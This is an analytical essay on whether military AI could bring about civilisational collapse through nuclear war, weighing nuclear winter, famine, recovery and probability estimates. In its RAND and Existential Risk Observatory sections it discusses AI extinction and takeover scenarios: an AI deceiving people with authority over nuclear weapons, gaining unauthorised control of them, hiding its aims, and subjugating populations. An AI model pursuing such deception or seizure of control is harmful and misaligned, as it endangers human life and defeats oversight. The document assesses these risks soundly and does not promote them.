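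Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, soot cools the northern hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by 5°C. The disturbance lasts about six years. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot comes down in the southern hemisphere.

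*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines damage to the ozone layer. Even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, and some of the harm would persist for a century. This harm is real but far too small to bring about collapse. Both studies start from 5 million tonnes or more of soot, so neither helps settle the disagreement with Los Alamos.

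The next major assessment of the effects of nuclear war should come from the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres has appointed a 21-member scientific panel to carry out the first UN study of this breadth since 1988, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has not yet published any findings, and its report is due at the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. At a public consultation in April 2026, speakers repeated existing warnings about famine and suggested which experts the panel should include, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

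### A smaller war with uncertain soot

In Xia and colleagues' largest war scenario, each warhead on a city puts about 34,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The table below gives a rough range by applying that rate to smaller wars. The last row divides the rate by 25, the factor by which the two groups' estimates differ.

| Assumption | Soot (million tonnes) | Comparable famine estimate |
|---|---|---|
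| 4,400 warheads on cities | 150 | 5.3 billion |
| 2,000 warheads, all on cities | 68 | Between 2.5 and 5.3 billion |
| 2,000 warheads, half on cities | 34 | About 2 billion |
| The same, but only half of those start firestorms | 17 | About 1 billion |
| Half on cities, with soot at the Los Alamos rate | 1.4 | Less than in the smallest scenario |

These figures are illustrative and could be too high or too low. The first thousand warheads would probably hit the largest cities, which have the most to burn, but several might hit the same city and burn the same buildings. The Los Alamos rate also comes from much smaller bombs than those in this table.

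The range is so wide that any single death toll for nuclear winter mainly reflects an assumption about soot. But even the last row describes a war in which a thousand warheads have exploded over cities. Even if Los Alamos is entirely right about soot, the world would still have lost the industry, ports and grain exports of its largest powers. Collapse would then be much less certain but still possible, and it would depend on the damage to trade and government instead of the loss of sunlight.

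### Food stocks, diets and emergency foods

Critics of the famine estimates argue that people would act before the food ran out. The world usually stores enough grain to last about four months, and governments could make it last longer by rationing it from the first day. Farmers could kill most of their livestock and give people the feed, as some did in New England in 1816, when the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia cooled the summer. They could also plant hardier crops or move production towards the equator, where the cooling would be milder.

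In Xia and colleagues' main calculation, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. But they also find that the same harvest would feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. A famine on this scale would therefore be partly a failure of politics. That isn't very reassuring, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

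With 150 million tonnes of soot, the world would have less than a third of its normal calories even if households wasted nothing, and equal rations would starve nearly everyone. Survival would require foods that need little sunlight. Researchers have proposed seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas.

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets from such foods for this scenario, but warns that the result depends on how well industry, energy supplies and trade survive. Factories in Brazil or Indonesia might escape the bombs, but they would still need spare parts, chemicals and electricity, and would have to expand enormously within about a year. Xia and colleagues doubt that food production could change quickly enough to help in the second year.

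Nobody has tested much of this. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, crop models aren't calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter, so plants might do better or worse than the models predict. Pennsylvania State University and the research group Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) had begun growing plants under those conditions but had not finished their first trials when the paper was written. The models also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would reduce harvests further, and most of the ways farmers could adapt to limit the losses.

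### Why RAND doubts extinction

In RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered how AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change to kill everyone. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

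They concluded that an AI most likely could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

The other two methods were harder to dismiss. A combination of diseases might in principle kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, but very large amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases might leave none. Someone would have to manufacture those gases for years without being stopped.

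The team judged that in every scenario an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had broken down. Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging" to carry out and says none could happen by accident, though he accepts that someone might build an AI that meets all four requirements.

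Most other writers agree that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, as does the review *Extinction of the human species*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is much more pessimistic and compares nuclear winter to the event that killed the dinosaurs, but it predicts the death of "most humans", not all. The conclusion also depends on the present size of arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* points out that the risk could rise considerably if states built that many again.

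### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, thinks the RAND team was overconfident. It objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

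The point about time is good, because RAND's scenarios assume that free people resist and hide throughout. The Dutch example is less convincing, because a German army had already invaded the country and its soldiers were there to enforce the surrender. An AI would also need some way to enforce a surrender, which brings back the questions about robots and human helpers. The reply also describes a different danger. Gaining control of a population doesn't make nuclear weapons more destructive, so RAND's finding about them still stands.

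The Observatory points out that RAND took seriously the possibility that AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND excluded these as extinction threats only because it expected some people to survive the nuclear winter.

That is why RAND's study, for which Vermeer writes that "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough", can't refute a claim about collapse. He expects an all-out nuclear war to be cataclysmic. If Xia and colleagues' largest estimate is right, roughly 1.4 billion people out of 6.7 billion would still have food after two years. Humanity would be far from extinct, but few governments, hospitals or power grids would still work as they do now.

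The reasons for doubting extinction don't count against collapse. The species is hard to destroy because people live almost everywhere and a few thousand survivors could be enough to continue it. Modern supply systems are much more concentrated. They depend on a limited number of ports, refineries and chip factories, many of them in countries that a large nuclear war would hit. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that avoiding one of these outcomes doesn't show that humanity has avoided the others.

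### Where recovery could begin

Survivors would have the best chance in places with few targets, a mild climate and more farmland than they need. Australia does unusually well in Xia and colleagues' results because it grows a lot of wheat, which the cooling might not harm much. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive large numbers of refugees.

*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* works out how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops if foreign trade ended. The country also has large stocks of milk powder and frozen meat waiting for export. But its farms run on imported diesel, and it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so without trade it could have enough land to feed its people but too little fuel to harvest the crops.

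In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez, now an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, considered, among other cases, a catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of people, destroyed much of the infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. She thought humanity would then be fairly unlikely to die out. Hundreds of millions of people would remain, scattered across many places, so one group's failure would not doom the others. Stored food, tools and fuel would give many survivors time to learn to farm or fish. They would also have books, examples of working machines and vast amounts of refined metal, none of which the first farmers had.

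Her argument is strongest on survival. There is less historical evidence about rebuilding an industrial society. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution began only once. The science writer Lewis Dartnell has pointed out that earlier generations used up much of the easily reached coal and oil. He thinks a second industrial revolution might still be possible with charcoal, water power and wind, though slower and harder. This problem would be much less serious if even one industrial country came through the war with its mines and power stations intact.

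### Past collapses

Societies can lose a large share of their people without collapsing. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in about five years, yet kingdoms, courts and the Church survived. The plague left buildings and fields undamaged, and survivors often earned higher wages. A nuclear war that killed the same share of people would also destroy much of what the survivors needed for work.

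When institutions did fail, recovery could take centuries. After the palace societies of Greece fell in about 1200 BC, Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and only tens of thousands by the mid-sixth century. But those collapses were regional. Egypt survived the Bronze Age crisis, although weakened, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. Neighbouring societies preserved skills, crops and writing, and trade later brought them back.

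In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge argues that many past collapses were less terrible for ordinary people than for their rulers, and that some people became healthier. He expects a global collapse to be far worse. Most people in earlier societies farmed, so they could still feed themselves when the state disappeared. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, and in the United States the share is below 2 per cent. City dwellers could not easily turn to farming, particularly if the land had frozen.

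On this view, the richest countries might be the least able to cope, while subsistence farmers in the tropics might barely notice the end of world trade. That is plausible unless the war causes a severe nuclear winter. Those farmers would then lose their harvests too, and with no imports to replace them, they could be among the first to starve.

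## Estimating the probability over several decades

A route from military AI to collapse can have no missing steps and still be very unlikely. The strong form of the claim is a forecast, so it needs a probability and a date as well as a mechanism. Nobody can measure most of the numbers in such a forecast, but writing them down shows which matter most and how high they would have to be to make collapse more likely than not.

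### From a yearly hazard to a risk over decades

The annual hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the hazard is *p* every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Annual hazard | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
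|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 2.3% | 21% | 50% | 69% |

A risk of collapse of about 2.3 per cent a year adds up to an even chance over 30 years, though few people would notice a risk that small in any single year.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes two common mistakes in working out a long-term risk from an annual one. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 63.4 per cent, but some people add up the years and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent. Adding is roughly right for small risks over short periods. For a risk of 1 per cent a year over 30 years, it gives 30 per cent instead of 26. At 4 per cent a year over the same period, it gives an impossible 120 per cent instead of 71. Psychologists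 have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast a small risk accumulates.

### What 81 years without nuclear war imply

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One simple way to forecast from that record is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every annual probability of nuclear war from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before looking at the evidence. After *n* years without a nuclear war, this gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next year will also be free of one.

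After 81 years without nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in the next year is 82/83. If that year passes safely, the chance for the following year is 83/84, and so on up to 111/112 for the thirtieth. Multiplying these fractions gives 82/112, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 30 years. The chance of at least one nuclear war in that period is therefore 30/112, or about 27 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior treats a yearly hazard between 90 and 91 per cent and one between 0 and 1 per cent as equally plausible, which is hard to defend. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low hazards and leads to an estimate of about 15 per cent from the same record.

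The figure also depends on leaving out 1945. With the uniform prior, counting that year as a nuclear war raises the result to 46 per cent. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a good reason to treat 1945 as a different kind of case. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender, and it had none of its own to deter an attack.

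Survivorship bias weakens the inference too, as it does for the record of false alarms. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1 per cent a year, there would be a 92 per cent chance of going 81 years without one, compared with only 8 per cent if the yearly chance were 3 per cent. The clean record would therefore normally be good evidence for the lower figure. It would be much weaker evidence if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, because nobody would be left to observe any other record. The effect is smaller for the wars that states could really fight, because even the worst famine estimates leave more than a billion people alive.

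Conditions have also changed. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so no nuclear exchange was possible. The danger was far greater in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and no treaty limits the two largest arsenals. An average over such different years is only a starting point for estimating the risk over the next 30. Since almost none of those years involved modern AI, the average can at best describe the risk without it.

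### A worked estimate of added risk

Three illustrative inputs are enough to estimate added risk, the difference that military AI makes to the probability of collapse:

1. Without military AI, the annual hazard of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent. With it, the hazard is 0.8 per cent.
2. A nuclear war becomes a full exchange with probability 0.4.
3. A full exchange causes civilisational collapse with probability 0.3.

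Over 30 years, the chance of a nuclear war is 14.0 per cent without military AI and 21.4 per cent with it. Multiplying each by 0.4 and then by 0.3 gives a 1.7 per cent chance of collapse without military AI and 2.6 per cent with it. The added risk is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 110.

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change | Added risk over 30 years (percentage points) |
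|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| AI raises the hazard only to 0.6% | 0.3 |
| AI raises the hazard to 1.5% | 2.7 |
| AI lowers the hazard to 0.4% | −0.3 |
| The hazard is 0.1% without AI and 0.16% with it | 0.2 |
| The hazard is 1% without AI and 1.6% with it | 1.5 |
| A war becomes a full exchange with probability 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A war becomes a full exchange with probability 0.8 | 1.8 |
| A full exchange causes collapse with probability 0.1 | 0.3 |
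| A full exchange causes collapse with probability 0.9 | 2.7 |

None of these changes seems far-fetched, and no single one takes the added risk above 3 points, but together they have a much larger effect. Two sensible people could reach estimates that differ by a factor of about 600. One might think AI raises the hazard only to 0.6 per cent and put the other two probabilities at 0.1 each, which gives an added risk of about 0.03 points. The other might think AI raises the hazard to 1.5 per cent and put the other two at 0.8 and 0.9, which gives about 16 points.

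The estimate gives reasonable support to the weak form of the claim, because few governments would knowingly accept a 1 in 110 chance of collapse from any other technology. It gives very little support to the strong form. With the original inputs, the probability of collapse would be only 12 per cent even if nuclear war were certain. For collapse to be more likely than not, both later probabilities have to be high as well. Even if they were 0.8 and 0.9, the annual hazard of nuclear war would have to be about 3.9 per cent, nearly five times the illustrative figure with AI.

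The calculation also counts only the first nuclear war. If a larger war could follow a limited one, the added risk would be closer to 1.1 points.

### Linked steps and several routes

Multiplying the inputs is correct only if each probability takes account of the earlier steps. AI that makes a nuclear war more likely might also make it harder to stop, for example by leaving leaders less time between strikes. If AI raised the chance of a full exchange from 0.4 to 0.5 as well as raising the hazard, the added risk would be about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.9.

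Uncertainty about one input can also be linked to uncertainty about another. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is fragile, so that a war becomes a full exchange with probability 0.7 and a full exchange causes collapse with probability 0.5. Otherwise the world is robust, and both probabilities are 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.12. But the chance that a war leads to collapse is 0.35 in the fragile world and 0.01 in the robust one, which averages 0.18. The added risk is then about 1.3 points. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the averages can therefore give an answer that is too low, even if every average is right.

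Adding routes is simpler, as long as no war is counted twice. False alarms, escalation and first strikes might each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard of nuclear war. Together they would account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in the worked estimate, so adding them again at the end would double-count them.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who assign no probabilities in their own scheme, warn that using a single multiplication for every danger from AI would hide the differences between mechanisms. This is a fair criticism of any formula that combines drones, pathogens and nuclear war. It applies less to the estimate here, which covers only routes to collapse through nuclear war, because those routes share their later steps.

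### Forecasts of nuclear war

Another approach is to ask specialists or people with a record of good forecasting. In 2024 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops with 36 specialists and expert forecasters on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of the crisis escalating from each stage to the next, starting with 100 more deaths and ending with a nuclear attack on an American state.

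For one crisis with China, their estimates of the probability of an all-out nuclear war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Five steps with a 10 per cent chance each give 1 in 100,000, while five steps with a 1 per cent chance each give 1 in 10 billion. Expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

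The participants agreed more about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, the conflict was more likely, by their figures, to stop there than to reach an all-out attack on the United States. This gives some support to the worked estimate, which puts the chance of a full exchange below one half. But the Carnegie Endowment counted even a nuclear test outside a country's own territory as use, and a conflict is easier to stop after a test than after an attack on a city.

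Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked the simpler question of how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The respondents were 110 experts, 41 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. The experts had all worked on nuclear policy or had closely related training, and the superforecasters had outperformed other people in earlier forecasting tournaments.

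The table lists this survey and older ones, newest first. The last column assumes that the same annual hazard continues for 30 years.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Central forecast | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 7% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | The same | 10% | 14% |
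| 2022 | 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 4% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 2% |
| 2022 | Metaculus forecasters | Full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 | 0.35% | 10% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 6% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 49% |
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 19% |

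The rows can't be read as a trend, because the surveys asked about events of very different sizes. A single bomb would have counted in the 2005 survey but probably not in the 2024 one, while the 2015 survey asked about a war deadlier than the Second World War. The forecast in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* came soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so extending it over 30 years assumes that the crisis lasts the whole time. For the 2015 survey, Williams and colleagues give 5 per cent in their text but 6.8 per cent by 2030 in a table. The table's figure would imply about 13 per cent over 30 years.

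In the worked estimate, the chance of a full exchange within 30 years with AI is about 9 per cent. That is about six times the superforecasters' figure and close to the experts' 7 per cent, although the experts were forecasting a much smaller event than a full exchange.

It isn't clear which group to believe. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within six months. Tetlock and colleagues checked a few forecasts over periods of up to 25 years and found that specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other people at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage in their own field. Neither result is much evidence about forecasts of nuclear war, which has not happened since the forecasters began. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from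 1 to 18.5 per cent.

Some of the survey's questions bear directly on AI. The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which suggests that the first-strike route does not account for a large share of the added risk. Participants also considered an agreement among the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council to jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and ban high-risk models from it. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent.

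Those answers give a rough check on the worked estimate. A fifth of the experts' 5 per cent is 1 percentage point. If three in ten such catastrophes led to collapse, the agreement would prevent about 0.3 points of collapse risk by 2045. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.02 points. Both results are below the worked estimate's 0.9 points, but they cover only 21 years and AI in nuclear command. AI in drones, cyberattacks or conventional targeting could still start a war.

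Estimates like these are judgements rather than measurements. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* observes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. A median usefully summarises what informed people believe, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty behind their answers.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and rated the risk from current models as low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could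 kill all humans’* reported.

Atalan objected that the figure rests on no credible analysis. Hubinger's post gave a reason for worry but did not show how he got from that reason to 10 per cent instead of 1 or 50. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the related complaint that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Its model of good practice is the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated how fast the energy would escape and found that the reaction could not sustain itself.

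The criticism is right that Hubinger's number is a judgement. But nobody has an equation for the aims of a superintelligence, as the physicists had for heat and nuclear reactions, so a confident figure of 0.1 per cent would rest on no better analysis. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how advanced models behave, but his estimate may be skewed upwards because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose his line of work.

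The best-known structured forecast is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The superforecasters' figure was much lower. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* notes that the two groups disagreed less about nuclear weapons than about AI.

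Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to a set of AI advances that later happened, and the experts gave 24.6 per cent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI timelines. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction, because a forecaster who misjudges when a model will pass a mathematics test could still be right that people will keep control of it.

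None of these forecasts is specifically about military AI, and they concern extinction rather than collapse. An estimate for military AI should include only the risk that armed forces add, but that could be important. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were right and military competition accounted for a tenth of it, military competition would add 1 percentage point within ten years, slightly more than the whole nuclear estimate adds in 30.

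### Predictions that failed

People have forecast nuclear disaster with great confidence before. In his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had been a scientist and a senior official, said that unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, some would go off within ten years. "That is the certainty," he said. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war.

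Snow expected disaster if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and more countries joined it. The first condition was only partly met, because in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. The other two largely were, as the Soviet arsenal grew quickly and China tested a bomb in 1964. Yet between his forecast and 1970, no nuclear weapon exploded outside a test. There were serious accidents. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but did not set off a nuclear explosion.

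He argued that if enough states made enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some of them off. The formula for accumulating risk supports this over a long enough period, but it doesn't show that an explosion would come within ten years. To be 99 per cent sure of that, he would have needed an annual risk of about 37 per cent, and nothing in the speech justifies a figure that high.

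Like the Cold War record, the failure of such forecasts is strong evidence against a very high annual risk but weak evidence against a moderate one. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 90 per cent over ten years and still 44 per cent over 81 years. So Snow was wrong to be certain, but the record doesn't show that nuclear war is unlikely. The security experts who in 2005 gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years weren't shown to be wrong when none came, since their forecast implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

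A warning may fail as a prediction because it led people to prevent the disaster, as defenders of failed warnings often argue. Public fear of fallout, for example, helped to bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But anyone whose prediction has failed can make this argument, so it deserves weight only when there is evidence that the warning changed what governments did.

Some forecasts are never tested. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. The Russians withdrew before that could happen, so it would be wrong to count this as a failed prediction or as a near miss that proves the estimate right.

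Forecasters have also been too complacent. After Japan's surrender in 1945, American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb ranged from two years to never. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the first Soviet test, in 1949, shocked almost everyone. Later forecasters overestimated how many other countries would build the bomb. These errors justify wider ranges around any forecast about military AI, but they don't show whether to raise or lower it.

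### Which decades

"Within decades" could mean 20 years or 90, and a forecast without an end date can never be proved wrong. A reasonable reading is 30 years, ending in 2056, which is long enough for a small yearly risk to add up and short enough for many people now alive to see the result.

The speed of AI progress makes any such period harder to handle. In the 2023 survey, which estimated an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, more than half of the experts thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI reached that level. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect human-level AI within a decade. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think technology is likely to advance by a century's worth in ten years if nobody agrees to slow down. Sceptics reply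 that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which are slow in most armed forces.

If the fast forecasts are right, evidence about today's warning software or language models will soon be out of date, and a constant hazard for 30 years is a poor assumption. The calculation can allow for this by giving each year its own hazard and multiplying together the chances of getting through each year. The figures below are invented:

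| Annual hazard of nuclear war | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 5% | 14% |
| 2% for 5 years, then 0.3% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.5% for 10 years, 1% for 10 years, then 2% for 10 years | 5% | 30% |

In the second row, a dangerous transition is followed by better safeguards or agreements that make the world safer than before. Most of the 30-year risk then falls in the first decade, so governments would gain most by acting at once. In the third row, the danger keeps growing, and a ten-year forecast would leave out most of it. The same concern can therefore look urgent or negligible depending on the period chosen.

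Someone who makes the strong claim should also give a probability for an earlier date. If the annual risk is constant, an even chance of collapse by 2056 implies about a 21 per cent chance by 2036. Ten years without a collapse would therefore be only slight evidence against that forecast, but strong evidence against a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and collapse soon after.
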